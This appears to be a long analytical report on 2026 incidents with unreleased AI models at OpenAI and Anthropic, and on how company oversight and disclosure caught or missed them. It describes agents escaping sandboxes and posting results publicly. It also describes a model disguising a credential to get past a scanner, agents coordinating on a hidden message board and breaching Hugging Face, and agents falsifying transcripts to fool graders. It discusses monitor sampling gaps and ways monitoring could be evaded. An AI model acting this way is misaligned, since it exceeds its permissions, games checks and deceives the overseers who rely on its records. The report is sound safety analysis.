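The gain in research speed was probably small too. Anthropic estimated that the fourfold productivity gain its staff reported would less than double its overall pace of progress, and that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times larger. In a survey of 18 employees, only one thought the model could already replace a junior researcher or engineer. Several early reports that it had made a major research contribution on its own turned out to be exaggerated. These are Anthropic's own judgements, and the company had an interest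 in a reassuring answer. But they are consistent with its decision to release a model of the same class two months later.

*g* would have to rise a great deal before a company would prefer internal use for profit. Models would need to do enough of the research that the company earned more by using an extra chip to run them for research than by using it to serve a customer. Rivals would have to be far behind, or be withholding their own best models, so that customers had no better alternative. Investors or a government would also have to pay for the chips until the research brought in money. A company preparing to go public would find that difficult, since its new shareholders would look at its sales.

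The release of GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that OpenAI had not reached this point by November 2026. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it was the company's first public model with a "high" rating for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI added monitoring, tightened its filters and still sold the model. It might withhold a model that was much better at research, and a public release doesn't show what the company was using internally by then.

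A profit-seeking company also has options between a full release and no release. It can sell a filtered version to everyone, give the full version to partners, and block the uses that help rivals most. As models become better at AI research, companies might restrict that ability first and keep selling the rest. The public model would still write excellent contracts and spreadsheets, but it would no longer be good evidence of what the company's researchers could do.

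### Telling caution from competition

There is a fairly strong case that Anthropic held the model back for the safety reason it gave. *Claude Mythos*, by the blogger thezvi, contrasts GPT-2, which OpenAI withheld as a general precaution, with Anthropic's model, which could have given any attacker with a credit card a large supply of unknown software flaws. Anthropic also gave the model to Google and Microsoft, which compete with it, and published a detailed account of the model's abilities. A company that mainly wanted to hide its progress would be unlikely to do either. Anthropic also states that its safety policy did not require it to withhold the model.

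Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview is weaker evidence against its stated reason for holding the model back than OpenBrain's internal use was in *AI 2027*. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), staff used the model heavily for coding and producing data, sometimes with little human involvement. But the company was mainly worried that outsiders would use the model to attack other people's software, and internal use did not give them access.

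Withholding Mythos Preview protected the public from hackers who might have used it, but did little to protect Anthropic from the model itself. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents with the model inside the company, nearly all involving earlier versions. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single test, for example, it shut down everyone else's similar tests, despite a warning to be careful. The 24-hour check had missed the most worrying kinds of behaviour, which appeared only in later use. Exame reported that by November Anthropic was telling Axios that keeping a system inside the company does not remove the risks.

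The terms for partners are harder to explain by danger alone. Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity, the skill that made it dangerous, and not for harmless work such as drafting a bank's contracts. Anthropic may have wanted to save chips for the most urgent work, or to keep a sometimes reckless model away from users who did not understand it. The terms also stopped Google and Microsoft from using the model to improve their own AI. The terms could serve all these purposes, and outsiders cannot tell from the wording which mattered most.

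Anthropic's written policy makes the motives even harder to separate. According to Understanding AI, the company promises in an appendix to delay a model with significant new capabilities if no other developer has released one. The delay lasts until Anthropic has a strong argument that release is safe or has lost its lead. This is a reasonable safety rule, because withholding a model achieves little once people can get the same ability elsewhere. But a company that cared only about its lead would also withhold its best model while it was ahead and release it when a rival caught up.

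Outsiders would learn more from cases where caution and protecting a lead would produce different decisions. If a rival released an equally capable model and the company still held its own back, even as it lost customers, that would be good evidence of caution. If the safeguards were ready and the company had enough chips, but it still kept the model for its researchers, it would more likely be protecting its lead.

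## What oversight missed and caught at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI's unreleased models reached other people's systems, while Anthropic's trouble with Mythos Preview stayed mostly inside the company. In the spring, one OpenAI model published its work on the internet against instructions, and in July about 700 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a copy of a model that works on a task by itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line. OpenAI's staff knew two weeks before the break-in that agents under test were misbehaving, but decided they did not need to stop the test.

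### A result posted to GitHub

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The company had built the model to work alone for very long periods, and some staff were already using it. Two months later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) revealed that the company had temporarily suspended that use because of the model's behaviour.

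In one incident, during an internal evaluation, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model and report the result only on Slack, a workplace chat service. It found one, but followed the benchmark's own instructions, which tell participants to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing website. The model was running in a *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment that blocked its internet access. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted the result.

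The new model made an ordinary mistake by following the wrong one of two conflicting instructions. Earlier models were confused too, but did no harm because they gave up on posting to GitHub when the sandbox blocked them. The new model's post leaked a training trick, a small harm that OpenAI could not undo. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

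In another case, the model tried to get private solutions that other systems had submitted. When a scanner blocked one of its login credentials, the model disguised the credential to get it through. It told its user what it was doing. A person reading along would have understood the plan, but a control that checked one action at a time did not detect it.

Long tasks also make short tests less informative. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing something seriously wrong in each hour of work, the chance is 0.8% over an eight-hour session and about 15% over a week of continuous work. A company that tested the model only in short sessions would probably not see the problem.

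OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to retain instructions better during long sessions and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour when OpenAI replayed some of the earlier cases. OpenAI then restored limited access.

OpenAI rated everything the safeguards missed in the replay as low severity. That seems too lenient in at least one case, where the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill. The command did no damage only because it timed out. Another weakness is that after the monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether to continue, and the user wants the work finished.

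By 20 July the model had been back in use for several weeks, and OpenAI had seen no further serious attempt to get around the safeguards. The GitHub post was at least ten weeks old by then, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, which would date it to 11 May at the latest, apparently before the Erdős announcement. OpenAI therefore publicised the model and its mathematics while keeping the model's misbehaviour secret.

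### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The July break-in grew out of a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn flaws in software into working attacks. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran the test without the filters and standing instructions that restrain its public models. It relied on sandboxes to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

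In its August technical report, OpenAI traced the trouble to May, when agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages. By 26 May, some had used the store to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed both the notes and the forbidden access.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about agents taking the ExploitGym test. The staff on call worked out that the agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into the network. They advised that there was no need to stop the test.

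The agents' activity overloaded the store on 4 July, and it failed. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it, so they took it offline and rebuilt it with several security holes closed. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or realise how much the agents' communication mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July, and within two days agents were online again and had a new message board. OpenAI had trained the model behind many of these agents while the first board was in use, so the model probably retained what it had learned from that board even after the rebuild removed it.

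The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of the workers, or processing units, behind its dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to be linked to hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

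Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's staff to agents attacking OpenAI's own research systems. They found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already done so, which was how OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the intrusion (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

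The agents inside OpenAI's systems had meanwhile read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, whose alert had started the investigation. Monitoring is much less reliable if the agents being monitored can obtain the credentials for it.

OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The most important was the alarm of 27 June, because it came 14 days before the break-in and the staff who answered it understood much of what the agents were doing. However, they misjudged how serious it was.

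### Why the agents did it

OpenAI invited three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had joined the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 were probably no more than 6% of the total.

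Both August reports describe the agents as trying to pass their test, but the reports differ on what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded that the agents were looking for solutions to copy. Hugging Face employee Adrien Carreira gave a similar account in Fortune (2026), adding that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic grader worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the codes that prove a task complete. But they believed the grader would also read the record of their work and reject codes obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it, which led to the attack. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not built this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their codes, without attacking Hugging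 Face.

This account is more worrying for oversight than OpenAI's. A company can deal with agents that steal answers by blocking access to the answers, but agents that try to work out what their examiner will see, and then change it, could undermine any safeguard that relies on the same records.

Some agents did alter those records. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the investigators found small falsifications that made it look as if the agent had run a different command. But OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both findings could be true if OpenAI keeps a separate log that the agents could not change. OpenAI also found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers, and the agents described their tricks very openly in their chain of thought.

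Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause, because an agent with an impossible task and a lot of time has little left to try except cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had 898 tasks, including 198 (about 22%) that no model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Agents that had more time to think were also more likely to find the board and join in.

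Training had also rewarded this kind of behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the website had no way to set it. The agent took administrator control of its computer, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model behind the attack. The loss-of-control scenario by Stix and colleagues relies on the same mechanism.

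The investigators had good access to the agents' behaviour but much less to the company's. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to have AI agents read much of them, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI excluded the earlier training incidents and its response from the investigation. Outsiders therefore have an independent account of why the agents attacked, but only OpenAI's account of why its staff let the test continue in June.

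### How long discovery and disclosure took

California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists an Australian case among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face disclosure.

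Anthropic then said that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the disclosure to 30 July and traces the evaluations back to April. In the final case, an agent escaped from an OpenAI training run in September, and the company had reported it by the 25th, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

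| Event in 2026 | Setting | When it happened | Who discovered it | Who disclosed it | Days from event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post to GitHub | Test, during a period of limited internal use | By 11 May | OpenAI, which soon closed the post | OpenAI, 20 July | At least 70 |
| Australian government websites | Test, according to the complaint | June | Not stated | OpenAI, between 21 July and mid-November | 21 to 168 |
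| Hugging Face | Test | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI found its own link on 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July | 5 for Hugging Face, 10 for OpenAI |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Tests | From April | Anthropic, by 30 July | Anthropic, 30 July | 91 to 120 for the earliest |
| Escape from a training run | Training | 20 September | OpenAI, within 15 minutes | OpenAI, by 25 September | 5 at most |

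None of these is a clear case of staff using a model for everyday work, although the GitHub post comes close. Models also misbehaved in everyday work, but in the examples of this that OpenAI published, they stayed within the company's systems. Before July, OpenAI had mainly monitored models' reasoning when staff used them for coding, which is not where the more serious incidents happened. It had paid less attention to training and tests.

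OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach one day after discovering it. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public and might have named OpenAI itself, since it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. Nobody outside OpenAI knew there was anything to ask about the GitHub post, and the company took at least ten weeks to disclose it. In the September case, OpenAI reported a problem within days without an outside victim coming forward first, although by then it was under far more scrutiny.

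### What OpenAI paused and what it changed

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests on 20 July. Five days later it halted all work with the main model behind the attack and with models derived from it. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards success) for two weeks on the models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

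By then OpenAI also had evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* called Astra's delay perhaps the first public case of a leading company slowing a model because of such concerns.

The new monitoring covers all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Automatic detectors scan the models' internal activity, and other AI systems investigate anything suspicious. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects the responsible staff to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

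OpenAI estimates that this adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. *AI 2027* assumed 10% for a similar monitor. Even at 20%, a company could still monitor much of its models' work.

When OpenAI replayed the July events, the new system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the system with this attack in mind. An early alarm also helps only if somebody acts on it, and in June OpenAI had an alarm two weeks ahead.

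The September escape was a better test because it was new. A model in training found a gap in the network settings and reached the internet. The system raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later. California alleges that the run continued for two hours after detection. If so, the delay was now in stopping the problem rather than noticing it. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

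OpenAI has since built a central control that can cut off the models' output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. At September's response times, an immediate order would have ended the run in less than 19 minutes. Deciding when to give that order was the difficult part in both June and September, and the control does not make that decision.

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out different safeguards for three stages of a model's life. A model needs to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

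| Stage | What the model does | What OpenAI relies on most |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Trains and takes tests in sandboxes, without live internet access | Isolation and monitoring, because the model may not be aligned |
| Internal use | Works for staff, with wider access to the internet, Slack, code and company systems | Alignment, controls in the software around the model, and live monitoring |
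| Release | Works for customers | Alignment and controls such as filters, standing instructions and a second model that reviews risky actions |

The review before internal use is close to what Stix and colleagues had proposed. The new safeguards also correct an imbalance from July, when the instructions and software in OpenAI's public product protected its customers but Hugging Face was exposed to agents running without them. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that these instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems during ExploitGym.

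OpenAI still does the reviews itself. Its internal safety group, overseen by a board committee, "may" review a decision. In November, OpenAI agreed to give four outside evaluators access to internal models. It had already postponed GPT-6.1 Astra by then.

### Stopping at a cost, or stopping too late

OpenAI's defenders can point out that it repeatedly gave up research time. Transformer quotes an employee known as Roon, who thought it a good sign for safety that the company had taken down a "well loved system" even though this slowed its own research. No law required OpenAI to withdraw the model that posted to GitHub. The later pauses affected much more of the company's work, and Help Net Security reports significant costs and delays.

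Hugging Face noticed and announced the break-in on its systems before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, which supports the opposite reading. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

California's lawsuit of 16 November claims that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 cases public. Losing control of an agent does not mean that it carried out a successful attack, and no court has ruled on the claims. An OpenAI spokesperson replied in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Anthropic and Meta have reported similar escapes, but this does not explain why the June test continued.

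The pauses after July are weaker evidence of restraint than they seem, since the attack was public by then and carrying on as before would also have hurt OpenAI. The withdrawal of the GitHub model is more informative, because OpenAI acted without a public victim or an outside complaint. The decision of 27 June is evidence against restraint, because the staff on call let a test run when stopping it would have caused little disruption.

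The evidence favours the critics on what happened before 20 July and OpenAI on much of what it did afterwards. The company was willing to stop once it recognised a serious problem, but it misjudged the most serious one and recognised it only after Hugging Face had been harmed.

### What the events add to the argument

These events most clearly support the fourth step of the argument about secret models, in which a model's output outgrows what staff can check. No team could have read the work of tens of thousands of agents as they produced it. The volume is also growing. Transformer reports that the share of OpenAI's computing power used to write internal AI code grew a hundredfold in six months.

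But people could still understand the agents, unlike Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, which becomes too clever for that. The agents wrote down what they were planning, and the staff on call in June worked out much of it. OpenAI could have prevented at least some of the harm with monitoring methods it already had and a stricter rule about when to stop.

The events also provide some support for the first step. The main model behind the attack was a research prototype that few staff used and that OpenAI never meant to release. However, it was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so its existence does not establish a large gap between internal and public models. The events provide little evidence about the second and third steps, because they do not show how much such models speed up research.

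The evidence on the fifth step is mixed. Outsiders did not know about the GitHub incident for ten weeks. But the July agents revealed themselves by attacking another company, and a model that does this is hard to keep secret for long.

Neither event shows a model pursuing long-term aims of its own. The agents were trying to pass their tests, and the GitHub model was trying to submit its result. The most suggestive evidence to the contrary is a Reuters report, cited by Transformer, that an internal model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could escape OpenAI's restrictions. Some agents in July also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. They were therefore not just pursuing their own scores, but the group was still trying to beat the grader.

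Agents can still cause lasting trouble without a long-term plan. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's systems.

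## Anthropic's Model 2 and the checking of company disclosures

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach after Hugging Face had announced the attack. Anthropic volunteered more in August 2026, when it published a 186-page risk report describing an unreleased model and several failures in its own safety work that outsiders had not known about. One of these failures had lasted eleven months and made Anthropic's previous risk report wrong.

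### What Anthropic disclosed about Model 2

Anthropic's risk reports assess the dangers of all its models, including those only its staff can use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, mainly covered Claude Opus 4.6, which customers could also use. By 15 July, the cut-off date for the August report, the company's most capable model was one it had no plans to release.

Model 2 is an unreleased Anthropic model. It is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and noticeably better at many internal tasks, though the improvement is smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Staff use it heavily for coding, agentic work and producing data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of many exploratory models it trains but does not intend to release.

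Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 depends on the measure. On Anthropic's general capability index, it leads by about 1.5 points, with a wide margin of error. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) equates this with roughly a month of progress. The lead looks larger on CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%, so Model 2 closes more than a third of the gap between Mythos 5 and that level.

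CoBench somewhat exaggerates the difference, because Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably. If those made up half of the original set and both newer models could solve all of them, the lead on the full set would be about 6 points instead of 12.5. But a model can be slightly ahead in general and well ahead at the work that matters for building its successor. thezvi guesses that Anthropic did not give Model 2 a full range of general skills because it was meant for internal work. If that is right, a general index would understate the part of the gap between internal and public models that matters most to the argument about secret models.

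Anthropic is withholding Model 2 but has not kept it secret. Its reason for withholding the model is less clear than it was for Mythos Preview. thezvi suggests the model may be too specialised to sell, too dangerous, or too useful to rivals. Specialisation is the most mundane explanation and fits best with what Anthropic told Axios, but the published scores don't rule out the others.

Anthropic held a short review before giving more of its staff access to Model 2. The review was mostly discussions among senior people, and much of the evidence came from earlier versions of the model. Anthropic first used Model 2 where the company's controls were better. The model has not gone through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a public release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic therefore knows less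 about Model 2, which helps build its successors, than about the models it releases to customers.

### How Anthropic reasons from evidence to a rating

Anthropic's misalignment rating covers models that deliberately cause or prepare a catastrophe. It doesn't cover honest mistakes or sloppy code. Anthropic lists eight ways a model could do this, from sabotaging safety research to undermining decisions inside governments.

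*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) reconstructs the argument. For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic in effect multiplies three quantities:

risk = chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Harm if it occurs | Share that safeguards miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High, since staff have seen it | Low | Low |
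| Unknown, across many situations | Very low | No estimate | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, only in particular situations | Low, taken together with harm | Low, taken together with chance | Low |

Anthropic adds up the three rows and argues separately that two remaining risks are low: harm by a route missing from its list of eight, and someone deliberately corrupting a model. thezvi finds the argument about missing routes weak, because a company's good answers to eight dangers it has thought hard about are little evidence of how it would cope with a ninth.

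Most of the words in the table depend on the claim that current models are unlikely to be able to hide their reasoning and actions from Anthropic's checks. If that is true, the fact that staff have seen no plotting is good evidence that there is none. If it is false, several quantities rise at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unknown fault has a 2% chance of existing and safeguards would miss 20% of the harm. The product is 0.4%. If models could hide well, the chance might be 10% and the share missed 80%, making the product 8%, twenty times as high.

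Anthropic's evidence for the claim is that its models do badly in tests of silent reasoning, of disguising their actions and of keeping plans out of their chain of thought. Anthropic itself found a flaw in this evidence. During training, the system that calculates rewards accidentally had access to the chain of thought in 5.1% of episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. A model trained this way can learn to write reasoning that earns a reward, whether or not it reflects what the model is doing. Anthropic believes the error made Mythos Preview's reasoning less useful for monitoring. On earlier occasions, Anthropic had believed it had removed almost all such leaks, and then found more.

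### Whether the monitors would notice

Anthropic also argues that a misaligned model would have to try something harmful more than once, that some attempts would fall where monitors are looking, and that one detection would be enough for staff to step in. The sampling rates make it possible to test part of this. If a monitor reads a random share *s* of the traffic, the chance that it reads at least one of *n* harmful actions is

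1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

Anthropic has one monitor, based on Claude Opus 4.6, that reads only what a model writes. It covers all output that includes extended reasoning from the most common agent tools, and 5% of such output from elsewhere when the model is using tools. A second monitor, based on Opus 4.8, also reads the instructions the model received, but it samples less output. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) gives the sampling rates.

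| Traffic and monitor | Share read | Chance of reading at least one of 10 harmful actions | Of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky actions by common coding agents, second monitor | 25% | 94% | Almost 100% |
| Other tool use with extended reasoning, first monitor | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| Other tool use through the internal interface, second monitor | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |

The argument works well for ordinary coding but badly for less typical work. The figures are upper limits on what monitoring catches, because a monitor can read a harmful action without recognising it. Anthropic then filters the alerts to reduce false alarms, and in two of its tests the filter removed most of the real problems. AI control researchers read about 50 of the remaining records a week.

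A misaligned model would do even better if it knew which work is not monitored. Anthropic concedes that its monitoring has gaps a sufficiently aware model could predict, and that there are simple ways to switch the monitoring off. When staff asked Mythos 5 and Model 2 to guess the system's main weaknesses, neither model mentioned the gaps or the ways to switch it off. This is only mildly reassuring, because a model that planned to use a weakness would not mention it either.

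Past experience is another reason for doubt. According to thezvi, Anthropic ran an evaluation in which its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and broke into real systems in three incidents. Nobody at Anthropic noticed until OpenAI's disclosures prompted a search of old records, even though the models had made no great effort to hide and there was plenty of evidence.

### From "very low" to "low"

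Anthropic gave these ratings in its two risk reports of 2026:

| Danger | February | August |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings (called sabotage in February) | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
| Known kinds of biological and chemical weapons | Very low but not negligible, later corrected to low | Low but not negligible |
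| New kinds of biological and chemical weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

In its April update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic still rated misalignment risk as very low, but higher than for earlier models. The executive summary of the June system card gave the rating as "low" until Anthropic corrected it to "very low" on 25 June, to match the body of the document. In August, Anthropic intentionally changed the rating to "low." Anthropic has not attached probabilities to these ratings, so readers can tell that the estimated risk rose, but not by how much.

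The main reason for the change was models' behavior in cybersecurity tests. According to rud.is, the most important case was a test by UK AISI, which gave models live internet access and removed their normal safeguards. The institute ran one exercise 122 times between 25 and 28 July. In ten of those runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The runs took place after the report's cut-off date, and Anthropic had not yet read the records when it published the report.

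Anthropic also wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it had raised the rating because it was less certain. This was a sensible precaution, but it casts doubt on the method, because the formal argument gave the same answer before and after several serious incidents and people had to overrule it. Senior staff disagreed about whether to do so, according to The Next Web. thezvi would have gone further and called the risk medium.

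Anthropic wrote that its most concrete task-based tests of automated research "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". When every new model scores close to the maximum, a test cannot distinguish a small improvement from a large one. Anthropic now relies more on CoBench, staff surveys and its own estimate that AI has made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. These are harder for outsiders to repeat because they use the company's private test problems and its employees' opinions.

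The section on automated research was already disputed when the tests still worked. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), written after METR had seen non-public material, concluded that the February report did not adequately support its rating of "very low", and criticised the rigour of the argument. This criticism does not imply that the risk was high, since a company can rate a risk correctly and still publish too little to justify the rating.

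Anthropic also writes the thresholds its models are judged against. For new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, the threshold used to be a model that could "significantly help" a capable group. It is now a model that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may give significant help, but finds that they do not meet the new definition. The change might be an improvement, since the old wording was vague. But an outsider who tracked only whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold would have missed the change.

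### Eleven months without the filters

Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. In February it listed such filters among the protections for its strongest models. The filters protected the models that customers used, but they had never run on the platforms where contractors write and rate conversations to help train Claude.

This lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with the filters, to April 2026. About 50,000 people used the platforms and had around 133 million exchanges with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many had not gone through any screening that would have stopped even an amateur with bad intentions. Most users could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

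A setting intended for internal use caused this by turning off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have blocked. The list of suspicious requests from the platforms would have been empty whether or not anyone had asked anything dangerous.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people whose job was to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 of the safeguard tests, chosen at random. They found no clear misuse, though a few conversations could have served either a good or a bad purpose.

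Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the actual danger, partly because most conversations were short and making a biological weapon would take weeks of help. That is plausible, but the average contractor had about 2,660 exchanges and could have spread a project over many short conversations. A search that judged each conversation separately might miss such a project. Anthropic itself defends storing customers' data for 30 days on the grounds that a dangerous project may become visible only across many harmless-looking requests.

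Nothing suggests that Anthropic knew about the gap when it wrote the February report. It had left the contractors' platforms out of its assessment. It has since changed the February rating for known kinds of weapons from "very low" to "low", and it now thinks other undiscovered gaps are more likely.

Charnock and colleagues, who presented their disclosure proposals at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that companies have only weak incentives to mislead because others can hold their published claims against them. This is a fair answer to the worry about lying, but it does not help when a company believes a claim that is wrong. In February, Anthropic would have given the same assurance to a regulator or a judge.

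Anthropic learned of other failures by chance or from outsiders. In April, an outside tip led it to a few contractors who had obtained an access key and used models beyond their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was keeping from the public, without the biological filters. In another case, an employee outside the monitoring system set an agent to work on a sensitive computing cluster, and it started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks. Staff noticed when one of those agents deleted many of other people's computing jobs. Anthropic thinks this was an accident but cannot confirm it, because it has no record of the agent's reasoning.

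### A sample disclosure for Model 2

Charnock and colleagues list four categories of information that companies should give about internally used models: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. The table applies their list to Model 2.

| Category | What Anthropic published | What outsiders would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Somewhat stronger than Mythos 5; 1.5 points ahead on the company's index; 62.8% on CoBench | How Model 2 is related to the public models; its share of the company's internal computing; scores on public tests of AI research |
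| Usage | Heavy use for coding, agentic work and producing data | How long it works without human direction; what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews; which data goes into the next model |
| Safety mitigations | How the monitors work and how much they read; a limited rollout first; an outside attack on the monitoring in February and March | The full set of pre-release tests; a new attack on the monitors using Model 2 itself; the withheld weaknesses, for a trusted reviewer |
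| Governance | A short review before internal use; past failures and the company's response | How many people can use the model; what they may not use it for; who can order a halt and on what evidence |

Anthropic's disclosures were best on safety mitigations, where it published a figure, 0.2%, so unflattering that few companies would release it. The largest gap is in usage, because a model used "heavily" could be one that suggests code to engineers or one that runs experiments on its own for days.

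Charnock and colleagues would prioritise four disclosures because they are useful and easy to make. Three cover the behaviour a company watches for and how it would respond, the difference in ability between internal and public models, and the safeguards. Anthropic answered each of these at least partly. The fourth is the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. thezvi infers from Anthropic's account of its AI code reviewer that people no longer do most internal code review. Publishing a percentage would settle this and reveal almost nothing to a rival.

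Charnock and colleagues considered asking how long each model had been in use, but gave the question a lower priority. It deserves a higher priority for measuring the gap between internal and public models. A start date for Model 2 would let outsiders calculate how long the public had gone without a model of that quality, and whether the delay was growing from one model to the next.

They also prefer regular reports to documents tied to a release, and Model 2 is a good argument for this. Anthropic publishes a system card when it releases a model, so a model it never releases might never get one. They suggest a report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. Anthropic's two reports were about six months apart, and the second was a month out of date when it appeared, because the company had released another model, Claude Opus 5, in that month.

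### Who gets to look behind the report

Somebody would have had to test the systems to uncover the missing filters. A longer list of questions would not have worked, because Anthropic would have answered them honestly but incorrectly. A simple test would have been to use every route by which people reach the models to send a request that the filters should block, and then check whether the filters blocked and recorded it.

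Since 29 April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of the company's board, request an external review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has a section on how to select reviewers and what access they get. The Trust did not request a review of the August report. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an earlier version of the policy required a review only if the company had significantly redacted the report and the model was "highly capable", which is a very high bar.

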